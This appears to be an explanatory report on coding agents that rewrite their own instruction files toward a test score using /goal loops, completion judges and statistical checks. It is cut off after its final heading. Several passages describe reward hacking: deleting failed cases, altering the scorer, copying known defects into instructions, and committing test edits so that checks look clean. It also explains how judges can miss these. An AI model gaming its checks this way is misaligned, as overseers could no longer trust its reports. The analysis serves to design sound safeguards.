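# Having a coding agent improve its own instructions toward a measurable goal

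## What the practice is and the terms it needs

A *coding agent* is a language model that carries out software tasks by repeatedly reading files, editing them and running commands. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers steer these agents with *instruction files*, text files that the agent loads as standing guidance. At first, people wrote this guidance by hand, watched how the agent used it and corrected it themselves. Developers can now have the agent make the corrections. The developer supplies tests and a target score, and the agent edits the instructions, runs the tests and repeats until the score reaches the target.

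OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a page of the Codex documentation, includes a template for this that begins with the command /goal. The developer fills in where the prompts are, which command runs the tests, and what score to reach. Codex must run the tests after each change, look at the cases that failed, and "keep the prompt edits minimal and targeted". It stops when the score reaches the target, or when any further change would need a person's guidance on product or policy.

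When a developer enters the completed template, Codex reads the prompt files, runs the test command and gets a score. It opens the failed cases, guesses what in the prompt caused them, changes a few lines and runs the command again. After an ordinary request, Codex would now report its result and wait. Under /goal, it checks whether the end state holds and starts another turn if it does not. OpenAI expects this can go on for hours without input. The template has no instruction for edits that lower the score, so Codex may undo such an edit, build on it or try something else.

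A *goal prompt* is an instruction that describes an end state and keeps the agent working over many turns until something judges that the agent has reached it.

### The REVIEW.md example

In a hypothetical example, a team uses an agent to review code and keeps the agent's review instructions in a file called REVIEW.md. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, developers can put a file with this name in the root of a repository to hold review rules. The team has collected 50 code changes, each with one known defect. The agent reviews each change using the current REVIEW.md, and the case passes if the review names the defect. Currently, 35 of the 50 cases pass, or 70%. The team sets a goal of 80%, so the agent has to find wording that raises the number of passing cases by at least five, to 40 or more.

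In a hypothetical run, the agent reads the 15 failed reviews and notices that several overlooked code that ignores an error. It adds a line to REVIEW.md about checking every call that can fail, and the score rises to 76%. It then adds a line about database queries, but the score drops to 74%, so it removes that line. A third edit, about values at the edge of a permitted range, raises the score to 80%, and the run ends. The agent has followed a *keep-or-revert loop*, in which it makes one change at a time, scores it, and keeps it if the score rose or restores the previous version if it didn't.

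The 50 changes and the rule for marking each one form an *evaluation suite*. The *scorer* is the program or model that turns the results into a number. Here it mostly counts, but it may need a language model to decide whether a written review names a particular defect. The *completion judge* decides whether the goal is met and the loop may stop. It need not be the scorer. In Claude Code, for instance, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and makes this decision. The *harness* is the code around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

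The team wants useful reviews, with comments that point to real problems and are few and clear enough that developers read them and act on them. The scorer checks only whether the one known defect appears somewhere in the review, and doesn't penalise false alarms. All 50 changes contain defects, so the suite has no case where the right review is a short approval. Adding an instruction to REVIEW.md to list every conceivable problem could therefore raise the pass rate from 70% to 80% while burying each real defect among twenty false ones. The pass rate is a *proxy*, a measure that the team uses in place of what it wants because it is easier to compute. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *Reward hacking* is raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure, as the agent would do if it copied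 the 50 known defects into REVIEW.md as a checklist.

A score can also mislead when nobody has gamed it. Suppose the agent adds a line about how refunds round in the payments module because one failed case involved that rounding. The line is true and makes the case pass, but it may never matter again. *Overfitting* is a gain on the cases the agent worked from that does not carry over to new cases. To detect it, the team needs a *held-out set*, cases that play no part in the loop and that the team scores only afterwards. The *development set* is the cases whose results the agent sees while it improves the instructions. In the example, all 50 cases are in the development set, so the team has no held-out set.

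*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a suite that OpenAI built for a very similar purpose, to test how well Codex applies the review rules in a team's AGENTS.md file. The suite contained known violations of the rules and "safe counterexamples", changes that the reviewer should leave alone. With the rules in place, Codex recovered 98% of the findings that the rules required, against 58.3% in the baseline control. Srikanth calls this measure coverage and lists three others: restraint (leaving clean changes free of needless comments), retention (still catching ordinary bugs that no rule mentions) and actionability (identifying the relevant rule, the place and the priority). He publishes no figure for restraint, which would have been useful because he also reports that broad instructions "could easily create noise". The post describes no loop that rewrites the rules,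 but it shows what the invented team's 50 cases leave out. They measure something like coverage, so an agent that optimises against them has no reason to preserve restraint, retention or actionability.

### What the agent edits, and what stays fixed

The phrase "improving its prompts" covers three different objects, and the consequences of an edit differ with each.

The agent may edit prompts that another program uses. For instance, a company may run a customer chatbot whose behaviour depends on a page of instructions in the repository. OpenAI's template fits this case unchanged. After the run, the chatbot behaves differently, but Codex approaches its next task as it did before.

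The agent may instead edit an instruction file that it will itself load in later sessions. Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md and Claude Code for files named CLAUDE.md. Both products also support skills, which are written procedures for a particular kind of task, stored in files named SKILL.md. OpenAI's *Customization* distinguishes these from memories, which carry over context from Codex's earlier work. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex assembles its instructions once, when a run or session starts, and joins the files it finds from the most general to the most specific. An agent that rewrites AGENTS.md during a session therefore does not reload it, and an evaluation command meant to measure the new text has to launch fresh sessions. By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined length reaches 32 KiB, so a loop that only adds rules will eventually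 add some that no later session reads in full. REVIEW.md also belongs with these files if the agent that rewrites it is the team's reviewer, and the example should be read that way.

A coding agent can also help write the goal itself. In Codex, a goal belongs to one thread, meaning one continuing conversation with its history of files read and commands run. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* distinguishes the goal from project-level instructions and suggests that a user who finds a goal hard to word ask Codex for a draft, then tighten the success condition before activating it. Claude Code gained a similar function on 10 August 2026, in the release recorded in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026). Claude can propose a completion condition for the user to accept or decline, and can set one directly if the user has already stated the outcome. Edits to a goal need closer scrutiny than edits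 to a prompt because they change what counts as finished. If the condition for REVIEW.md slips from 80% to 75%, the run ends sooner but the code reviews are no better. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends that a condition contain a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints on what must not change along the way. For the invented team, the condition might be that the evaluation command reports at least 80% and no file in the evaluation folder has changed.

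These edits don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a given text. If its code review score rises from 70% to 80%, only the instructions have changed. This makes the practice cheap and easy to reverse, since a developer can undo a week of edits by restoring last week's REVIEW.md. Whatever the agent has "learned" is also written in sentences that a person can read, unlike a change to the weights.

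### From a shell loop to a product command

The idea of running an agent over and over against one fixed instruction became popular through Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, who named his version after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates his post to July 2025. In its purest form, according to Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Ralph is one line of shell script:

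`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line sends the contents of PROMPT.md to the agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats this indefinitely. It has no target and no completion judge. Huntley watched the output and tuned the prompt himself, adding a sentence whenever the agent kept making the same mistake. But he also let the agent keep a file called AGENT.md, with instructions for compiling and running the project. He told it to update that file briefly whenever it learned something new, such as the correct form of a command that had taken it several attempts. An agent was therefore editing its own instruction file before any product had a goal command. It did so without a score, and Huntley says he sometimes woke up to a code base that no longer compiled.

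In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which does have a score. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, the agent edits the code that trains a small model, while a person shapes the agent's strategy in a separate file, program.md. Karpathy estimated that AI had written 90% of program.md, so this division was already a little blurred.

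The two large products, Codex and Claude Code, then added /goal commands within weeks of each other. On 30 April 2026 Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the Codex command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, except that Codex stops when it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget (tokens are the units of text providers use to meter a model). Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.133*, reports that the feature left its experimental stage on 21 May. By then Claude Code had its own /goal command, which Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists under version 2.1.139.

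By June the wider practice had a name, loop engineering. Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent" and quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops". Osmani uses "harness" for the environment in which a single agent runs, and "loop" for the level above it, which finds work, hands it out and checks the results. Osmani was also sceptical and warned about token costs. A month later PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) added a warning more relevant to this report, that passing tests does not make a solution good. Most of this discussion is about loops that write software. A loop that rewrites the agent's instructions is a special case that needs more care, because a mistake in an instruction file affects every task for which the agent loads it.

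### When a run counts as self-improvement

Researchers use a stricter term, "self-evolving", for agents that improve through their own work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 108 methods, describes an agent by three components, A = (S, H, θ). S is the agent's assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H is its architecture, including the harness, and θ is the model's weights. Rewriting REVIEW.md changes only S. Of the 108 methods, 51 mainly update the assets, 43 the architecture and 14 the weights.

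To count as self-evolving, an agent has to satisfy four conditions in Zhou and colleagues' account. The update must change a component of the agent itself, and it must come from experience and feedback in coding work. The agent must retain the update and actually use it later. Finally, the reuse must make later coding work more capable, reliable or efficient, and a comparison with the agent before the update, under comparable conditions, has to support this. They write the expected gain as

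ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

where A is the old agent and A′ the updated one, s is the score on a case q, B is a budget that both agents share, and the average runs over the whole range of tasks for which someone claims that the update helps.

Most uses of /goal fail the first condition because they change something other than the agent, such as the code base being migrated to a new framework or the customers' chatbot being tuned. The REVIEW.md run does change the agent, and it draws on feedback from code reviews. It also meets the condition on reuse if the team keeps the file and the agent loads it in later reviews. Huntley's AGENT.md meets the same conditions.

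The condition on improvement is the hard one to meet. The invented team knows that s rose by ten points on 50 cases the agent had studied, but the formula averages over the changes the team's developers will submit next month. A retained lesson also may not help. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which gave an existing repair agent memories from earlier tasks and did no better than the agent without them, probably because some of the memories were distracting. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy on held-out tasks, and reporting regressions and costs alongside the gains. A /goal run that ends at its target includes that comparison only if the developer built it in.

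So after a run finishes, the team still has to find out whether the agent's edits caused the score to rise and whether the gain holds on code changes that weren't used in the loop. It also has to check whether the agent now writes reviews that its developers can use or merely raises more complaints.

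## How goal commands keep an agent working and decide that it has finished

Claude Code and Codex both send the agent back to work when it stops short of its goal. In Claude Code, a second model decides when the agent can stop, while in Codex the model that did the work decides, after an audit that its instructions require. In both products the working agent normally runs the evaluation command, so the decision relies on a result that the agent itself produced.

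### One cycle in Claude Code

Suppose the example team enters /goal with the condition that `./eval/run.sh` reports at least 40 of 50 cases passed and `git status` shows no changes in the eval folder. Claude Code immediately starts a turn with the condition as the instruction. Claude reads REVIEW.md, runs the script, opens some of the failed reviews, edits REVIEW.md and runs the script again. The score is now 38, and Claude ends its turn.

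Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which is Haiku by default for customers who use Anthropic's own API. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. In this example, the reason might be that the last reported score was 38. If the verdict is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", meaning that the condition can never be met, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

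The evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so Anthropic advises developers to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. A test score works well because Claude runs the script and the result appears in the conversation. The evaluator can check the clause about the eval folder only if Claude runs `git status` and shows the output. A condition such as "developers find the reviews useful" would give the evaluator little evidence except Claude's opinion of its own reviews.

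A full evaluation of REVIEW.md takes 50 reviews in fresh sessions. This could take a while, so Claude may start them in the background and end its turn. Claude Code then skips the verdict for that turn and waits until a turn ends with nothing still running. After 30 minutes of waiting, a check-in comes due. Claude Code lists the running tasks and prompts Claude to read their output and deal with any that are stuck. Setting a goal also doesn't loosen Claude's permissions. In manual mode, Claude still asks before running any command that the settings don't already allow, so an unattended run could wait all night for someone to approve the evaluation script. Anthropic recommends auto mode for unattended goals.

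Anthropic built /goal on the Stop hook, a more general mechanism that runs every time Claude finishes a turn. Developers can write their own Stop hooks that run a script instead of asking a model. The team could write a script that runs the evaluation, compares the eval folder directly with a saved copy, and lets the session end only if both checks pass. The full evaluation would then run after every turn. The hook would also apply to every session that its settings file covers, so the team would probably want to remove it afterwards.

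### One cycle in Codex

Codex stores the goal outside the conversation. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the code that OpenAI merged in April 2026, in which a database table holds one goal per thread, with its objective, status, optional token budget, and the tokens and seconds used so far. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the text of the objective as both the starting prompt and the criteria for completion.

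When a turn ends, the runtime (the part of the harness that schedules turns) decides whether to start another. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's Chinese-language analysis of the source code, lists four conditions: the goal must be active, no other turn may be running, no user message may be waiting, and the thread must not be in Plan mode, in which Codex proposes work without carrying it out. Just before starting the turn, the runtime checks the database again in case the user has replaced the goal. It then inserts a hidden message built from a template called continuation.md, and the same agent continues in the same thread.

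On the day of the release, Willison wrote that the feature seemed to consist mainly of this template and a second one for when the budget runs out. Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, objects to that kind of reading and describes a goal as a state machine attached to the thread. Each description covers part of the design. Ordinary code decides whether Codex may continue, but the model decides whether the objective has been achieved, guided mainly by the template.

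Storing the goal in a database helps on long runs. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, Codex replaces older messages with a summary, which may lose details. The runtime reads the objective from the database each time, so the wording stays exact and a target of 80% can't turn into "about 80%" through repeated summaries. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) says that an ordinary chat message, by contrast, "drifts out of context". But Codex doesn't store subtasks with the goal, according to another close reading of the code, published on the Chinese developer platform CSDN. Codex has to work out what remains to be done from the current state of the files.

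The model has three tools for handling goals. It can read the current goal, create one if none exists, and change the status of an existing one. The status tool accepts only "complete" or "blocked" as its single argument, so the model can't use it to lower the target from 80% to 75% or give itself a larger budget. OpenAI describes completion in Codex as evidence-based, but when the model reports "complete", it submits no test result that the runtime could check.

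### What the completion audit can and cannot do

CSDN reprints the English text of continuation.md, a prompt that requires the model to treat completion as unproven and to derive concrete requirements from the objective. For each requirement, the model must identify what would prove it and then inspect the current files, command output or test results. Uncertain or indirect evidence counts as a failure. According to the prompt, the audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The prompt also forbids the model to redefine success around an easier task, or to choose a narrower solution because it is more likely to pass the current tests.

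Some projects that copied the goal feature use a version with the sentence "Do not accept proxy signals as completion by themselves." The text that CSDN reprints has a more specific rule, under which tests and green checks count as evidence only after the model has confirmed that they cover the relevant requirement.

The audit can help when the objective covers more than the tests measure. Suppose the team wants reviews that name the known defects and raise few false alarms. A score of 40 out of 50 is evidence only for the first part, so a model that follows the audit should notice the gap and look for evidence about false alarms before it stops. The audit should also prevent some careless mistakes, such as declaring success after running only ten cases or relying on memory of an earlier score.

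The instruction can't help when the objective is itself the proxy. If the team asks Codex to edit REVIEW.md until the suite passes 80% of its cases, then 40 passes meet the objective, however many false alarms come with them. The model compares the evidence with the written objective, which doesn't mention false alarms. But the prompt lets the model take requirements from the user's instructions and from any files that the objective refers to, so a team can give the audit more requirements to check by describing a good review in either place.

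The rule is also only a text instruction, so a model that ignored the intent of the task while editing may ignore it again while auditing. Only experiments can show how often such instructions change what models do.

### What each judge can miss

Claude Code uses an evaluator that is independent of the working agent but can't inspect anything directly. In Codex, the working agent judges its own work and can inspect anything it has access to when doing so.

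If the evaluation script saved its results and a bug made it print the saved score even after REVIEW.md had changed, Claude's evaluator would receive "40 of 50 passed" and could not detect that the number was out of date. Codex could detect this during its audit by checking when the script wrote the file, or by deleting the saved results and rerunning everything. The clause about `git status` has a similar weakness. If Claude edits a test case and commits the edit, `git status` reports a clean folder, and an evaluator that reads only this output will accept it. The team would do better to compare the eval folder with a specific earlier commit.

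If the agent decides that seven of the failed cases are unfair and leaves them out, the pass rate rises to 81% (35 of 43). In Codex, the same model then decides whether leaving them out was acceptable, with its earlier argument still in the conversation. Claude Code's evaluator did not make that argument, and if the condition mentions 50 cases, it has a good chance of noticing that the output mentions 43. But the evaluator is a small model and the conversation may be very long, so it could miss the difference. It may also accept Claude's explanation.

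It is unclear which weakness matters more. For a goal that depends on one number, an outdated or selective result seems the bigger danger, and a script in a Stop hook guards against it better than either model. For a goal with many written requirements, a script may be impossible to write, and Codex's ability to inspect files is very useful. In either product, a developer can also rerun the evaluation afterwards on a clean copy of the repository, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

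### A keep-or-revert loop inside a goal

Since a goal command leaves open what happens to an edit that lowers the score, the developer has to add a rule for it. OpenAI's *Iterate on difficult problems* gives a routine in which Codex scores the current version, finds the biggest cause of failure, makes one focused change, scores the result and records it. For REVIEW.md, with a strict rule for reverting, the loop might look like this:

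```
best_text  = read("REVIEW.md")
best_score = run_evaluation()          # 35 of 50
attempts   = 0
log("baseline", best_score)

while best_score < 40 and attempts < 15:
    past    = read("review-log.md")
    failure = commonest cause of the failed cases,
              skipping ideas that already failed in past
    make one edit to REVIEW.md that addresses failure
    score    = run_evaluation()
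    attempts = attempts + 1

    if score > best_score:
        best_text  = read("REVIEW.md")
        best_score = score
        decision   = "kept"
    else:
        write("REVIEW.md", best_text)
        decision   = "reverted"

    log(edit, score, cases gained, cases lost, decision, next idea)

report best_score and the log
```

The agent makes one edit per attempt so that it can tell which edit changed the score. If it adds four lines at once and passes three more cases, it can't tell whether all four lines helped or one did harm.

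OpenAI's routine is more lenient and has Codex go back to an earlier version only if the new one is clearly worse. The agent can therefore keep a change that has no benefit yet, such as reorganising the file, and build on it later. The drawback for an instruction file is that every line that made no difference stays in REVIEW.md and takes up room in each later review. The strict rule keeps the file shorter but may discard a useful line that happened to score badly once. Neither rule can distinguish a real gain of one case from luck.

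The log is the loop's memory. For the run described earlier, with some invented detail about individual cases, it might read:

| Attempt | Edit | Passed | Gained | Lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 35 | | | baseline |
| 1 | check every call that can fail | 38 | 4 | 1 | kept |
| 2 | look closely at database queries | 37 | 1 | 2 | reverted |
| 3 | check values at the edge of a permitted range | 40 | 2 | 0 | kept |

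Without a log, the reverted line about database queries is recorded only in the conversation, and once Codex or Claude Code has summarised that part, the agent may well try the line again. The log also records that the line fixed one case and broke two, which is more useful than the total because it suggests that a narrower version might work. OpenAI recommends recording the best scores so far, the last change, what got better or worse, and what Codex plans to try next, so that a new session can continue from the log.

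If the developer pastes this pseudocode into a goal, it is still only a request, so the agent may skip an evaluation because an edit looks harmless, or keep a line it likes despite the score. The developer could instead write the loop as an ordinary program that calls the agent only to make each edit. The program would then always compare the scores and restore the old file when needed, whatever the model thinks of its edit. An agent that runs the whole loop is more adaptable, though, which helps when the evaluation script breaks overnight and the environment needs repair.

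### Budgets, turn limits and blocked goals

Codex enforces a goal's token budget. The runtime counts the tokens that the thread has used and changes the goal's status to "budget-limited" when the total reaches the budget. It then inserts the second template, which contains instructions to start no new substantive work and to summarise the progress made, the work remaining and the next step. According to CSDN, the count includes output and new input but not input that the provider has cached, so a long conversation isn't counted again on every turn. A run can go somewhat over its budget because the runtime updates the count only at certain points, such as after a tool call.

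The runtime counts the tokens of the thread that holds the goal toward the budget. For REVIEW.md, the evaluation script launches 50 separate review sessions, which presumably don't count, although they may well cost more than the editing. A team that worries about the bill should also limit the number of evaluations, and the safest place for that limit is the evaluation script.

Claude Code shows how many tokens a goal has used, but Anthropic suggests limiting a run by writing the limit into the condition, for example by adding "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports its progress towards that limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached it. Since the limit is part of the condition, reaching turn 20 satisfies the condition just as reaching 80% does. If the evaluator reads the condition literally, it should give the verdict "met" to a run that ends after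 20 turns with a score of 76%, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. The developer would have to read the evaluator's reason to learn whether the run had reached 80% or the turn limit.

Codex avoids this confusion because it gives an exhausted budget its own status. In OpenAI's example, a goal to bring a response time below 120 milliseconds isn't done if Codex gets it from 180 to 135. Likewise, if the budget runs out at 76%, the new REVIEW.md may still be worth keeping, but the team can't say that it reached 80%. Nor does the team know whether the next edit would have got there or whether any wording could. The continuation prompt shows the model its remaining tokens on every turn and forbids it to mark a goal complete merely because the budget is nearly gone.

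"Blocked" is for a goal that can't advance without outside help. The first version of the feature didn't have this status, and patleeman lists only active, paused, budget-limited and complete. The later code that CSDN and 60ke describe adds "blocked", along with "usage-limited" for limits that apply outside the goal. The model may report "blocked" only after the same obstacle has stopped it for at least three consecutive turns. For example, if the key that the evaluation script needs has expired, Codex should look for a way around it on two more turns before giving up. The rule stops the agent from quitting at the first error, but wastes a few turns when the obstacle is real.

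An agent that is stuck at 76% with no ideas left fits neither status that it may set. It hasn't reached 80%, and the instructions forbid "blocked" for work that is merely hard, slow or uncertain. A protection against empty turns probably ends such a run. OpenAI says that if Codex starts a turn by itself and the model makes no tool call, the next automatic turn doesn't start. CSDN found this behaviour in a code comment but found no obvious separate setting for it. Claude Code has a similar protection. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the loop stops, and the goal stays set until the user's next message. Neither protection stops an agent that keeps making small, useless edits.

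Technical failures can also end or interrupt a run. Claude Code clears the goal when the user must fix a problem before the run can continue, such as an exhausted credit balance or an unavailable model. After a dropped connection, it retries up to three times and then pauses. If the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores the condition but resets the counts of turns, time and tokens, so the figures on the status screen may cover only the last part of the run.

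### Writing a goal for REVIEW.md

A developer in a hurry might write:

```
/goal Improve REVIEW.md until the evaluation suite passes 80%
```

This is measurable, and both products could work with it. But an agent could also satisfy it by deleting seven failed cases, by changing the scorer so that naming the right file is enough, or by flooding the reviews with comments. OpenAI's guide recommends six elements for a strong goal: the outcome, how to verify it, constraints on what must not get worse, boundaries on what the agent may use, a policy for choosing the next attempt, and a condition for stopping when blocked. With all six, the goal might read:

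```
/goal With REVIEW.md loaded, the reviewer names the known defect in at
least 40 of the 50 evaluation cases.

Verify this with a full run of ./eval/run.sh on the final text, and show
the output.

Keep the average number of comments per review at or below its starting
value. Do not put details of individual evaluation cases in REVIEW.md.

Edit only REVIEW.md and review-log.md. Change nothing in eval/.

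Make one change per attempt, then rerun the script. Keep the change if the
score rose. Otherwise restore the previous text. Log every attempt.

If the script cannot run, or 15 attempts have not reached 40, restore the
best version and stop. Report its score, what you tried and what you would
need to continue. Do not describe the goal as complete.
```

Every sentence in it is a request to a model. The table lists what each part is meant to prevent and what the team could add to enforce that part.

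| Element | What it should prevent | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reaching 80% by leaving out cases | A script that checks that all 50 cases ran |
| Verification | Success based on a partial run or an older text | A Stop hook, or a rerun by the developer on a clean copy |
| Constraints | Floods of comments, and a checklist of the 50 known defects | A script can count comments, but copied knowledge needs a human reader or new cases |
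| Boundaries | Changes to the cases or the scorer | File permissions, or a copy of eval/ that the agent can't write to |
| Iteration policy | Bundled edits and repeated failures | A program that runs the loop and calls the agent for each edit |
| Blocked condition | Endless attempts, or giving up and calling it success | A token budget in Codex, or a limit on runs in the evaluation script |

Codex enforces some limits without extra setup. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must ask before acting. The eval folder is normally inside the workspace, so the sandbox won't protect it by default. Codex also runs without network access unless the developer allows it. An evaluation that calls a model over the internet needs that permission, and the team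 should check what else it allows.

The constraint on comments only roughly measures usefulness, and the agent could satisfy it with a few long, rambling comments. OpenAI suggests combining checks that a script can compute with scores from a model that follows a written rubric, and setting a separate target for each. The team could have a model rate how useful each review is and require both a good rating and 40 passes. That makes the score harder to raise by accident or by cheating, but the rating is also a proxy for usefulness. OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to write the evaluation script. This is convenient, but the agent would be writing the test it has to pass, so a developer should read the script and lock it before the goal starts.

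According to *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), when engineers at the security company Trail of Bits ask Codex to draft a goal, they also ask it to identify how a future model might be lazy and to revise the criteria accordingly. This wasn't always enough. Codex tended to skip parts of a code base even when they explicitly asked it to read everything, so they built a tool, aicov, that records which lines it has read. Similarly, instead of relying on the agent to follow the rule about the eval folder, the invented team could have the evaluation script exit if any file there has changed.

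When a run on REVIEW.md ends successfully, Claude Code records an achieved goal and Codex changes a status to "complete". The Claude Code record means only that a small model read the conversation and judged the condition met. The Codex status means only that the working model audited its own work and concluded that it had met the goal. Even a script in a Stop hook shows only that its checks passed that time. The same REVIEW.md might score 37 if the team ran the 50 cases again.

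## What repeated scoring can and cannot guarantee

A keep-or-revert loop guarantees that its recorded best score never falls. The record for REVIEW.md can go from 35 passes to 38 to 40, but it can't then drop to 37. This holds however poor the agent's edits are, because the loop changes the record only when an edit scores higher.

The final file may have scored higher than the first only by chance. It also may not be the best file the agent could have written, because a strict loop tries lines one at a time and so rejects two lines that help only in combination. The loop may also never reach its target. If recognising 11 of the 50 defects takes knowledge of the production database that the reviewer doesn't have, no wording of REVIEW.md will raise the score above 39. The team will notice if the loop runs out of attempts below 80%, but they can't tell from a score of 40 alone whether the file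 reached it by luck.

### Reaching 80% without improving

Suppose none of the agent's edits makes any difference. Whatever REVIEW.md contains, the reviewer names the known defect with probability 0.7, independently for every case and every run. The number of passes per run of the suite then has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the probability that a single run reaches 40 or more passes is about 0.079.

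But over 20 runs, the probability that at least one reaches the target is 1 − (1 − 0.079)^20, or about 0.81. If one does, the agent stops there and reports that REVIEW.md has improved from 70% to 80%.

A simple safeguard is to require any version that reaches 40 to do so again in an immediate second run. Each attempt then has a probability of 0.079², or about 0.006, of succeeding by luck, and the probability of at least one false success in 20 attempts is about 0.12.

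| Attempts | Chance that one run reaches 80% | Chance that a version does so twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Requiring a second successful run also makes the team reject more good files. A version with a true pass rate of exactly 80% reaches 40 passes in one run with probability 0.58, and in two consecutive runs with probability 0.34, so the team would reject it about two times in three. If the team instead ran each version five times and required 200 passes out of 250, the risk of a false success in 20 attempts would fall below 1%, and the team would accept a true 80% version about half the time. But each attempt would then require 250 reviews.

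### Luck in the runs and luck in the cases

Real cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the reviewer always finds 25 of the 50 defects, never finds 5, and has a 50% chance of finding each of the other 20. The average is still 70%, but the reviewer now needs to find at least 15 of those 20 to reach the target. One run succeeds with a probability of about 0.02, and at least one of 20 runs succeeds with a probability of 0.34. Requiring a second run lowers the latter probability to below 0.01. In general, the variance of the number of passes is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases, where p is each case's chance of passing. For a given average, this sum is largest when all the cases are equally hard, so 0.81 is at the high end of the probability of reaching the target by luck when rerunning the same suite.

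Even when cases differ in difficulty, the score still depends partly on which 50 cases the team happened to collect. Suppose a reviewer always gives the same answer to the same input, and a new line in REVIEW.md makes it catch some defects it used to miss and miss some it used to catch. The gains and losses may balance over all the team's code, while the gains outnumber the losses on these 50 cases. A second run would give exactly the same 40 passes, so the team can detect this kind of luck only by testing the reviewer on new code changes.

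When two versions run on the same cases, only the cases where their results differ affect the comparison. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They put the standard error of a measured gain at √(v/n), where n is the number of cases and v is the variance of the difference on a single case. In their runs, v was roughly 0.03 to 0.2, which gives a standard error of 2.4 to 6.3 points with 50 cases, or one to three cases. The REVIEW.md loop kept two edits, one that gained three cases and one that gained two.

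### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even when the winner is a good file, its recorded score tends to exceed its true pass rate, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours versions that scored well by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the example where every version truly passes 70%, the best of 20 scores averages about 41 out of 50, or 82%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the same bias arises when people choose prompts by hand, even if the model learns nothing from the labelled data, because the same data are used both to choose the prompt and to report how good it is.

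The effect is still noticeable with 100 cases. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) simulates it for GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score well. With nine candidates that were no better than the starting prompt, the highest-scoring one appeared to gain 2.6 points in the median simulation and at least 4.6 points in 5% of simulations.

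Scores can be inflated and still rank versions correctly, for example if every score is five points too high. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) separated inflated scores from bad choices in a reanalysis of published searches for the best settings of machine-learning models. In about 60% of the searches that had found at least some real improvement, the final choice did at least as well on test data as every earlier leader. In about 10%, it did worse than the first choice tried. Tuning a model's settings is a different task from rewriting instructions, but the selection step is the same, and a team that adopts its loop's winner without a further check risks both an inflated score and a bad choice.

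A lucky score can also keep good edits out. Suppose REVIEW.md once scored 38 with a true pass rate of 70%, and the next edit raises the true rate to 75%. The new version must score at least 39 to replace the old one, and it has only about a 38% chance of doing so if the cases are equally hard. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would also keep out useless edits. Their measurements were consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

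The team could rescore the current best version alongside each new one, so that one lucky run doesn't inflate its score permanently. This doubles the amount of scoring and gives up the guarantee that the recorded score never falls, but that guarantee was worth little. Drawing new cases for every comparison would also remove luck from the choice of cases. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs, and it did not increase the final gain.

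### An error bound for versions fixed in advance

How far can a score be from the truth? Suppose the team writes m versions of REVIEW.md before seeing any results and scores each on the same n cases, drawn independently from the code changes it cares about. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that one version's score differs from its true pass rate by more than ε:

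Pr(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The probability that at least one of the m versions is off by that much can't exceed the sum of the m separate probabilities, so it is at most 2m exp(−2nε²). If the team accepts a risk δ that any of the scores is further off than the bound allows, it can set this expression equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 20 versions, 50 cases and a 5% risk, ε is about 26 points, so a version that scores 80% could have a true pass rate as low as 54%. For a single version scored on 1,000 fresh cases, ε is about 4 points at the same risk.

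Most of the difference comes from the number of cases. Scoring even one version on 50 cases gives a bound of 19 points, while scoring 20 versions on 1,000 cases gives a bound of about 6. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible pattern of results, and typical errors are much smaller. It applies only to the pass rate, so it would hold even if the passing reviews were full of false alarms.

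### What changes when the agent learns from the scores

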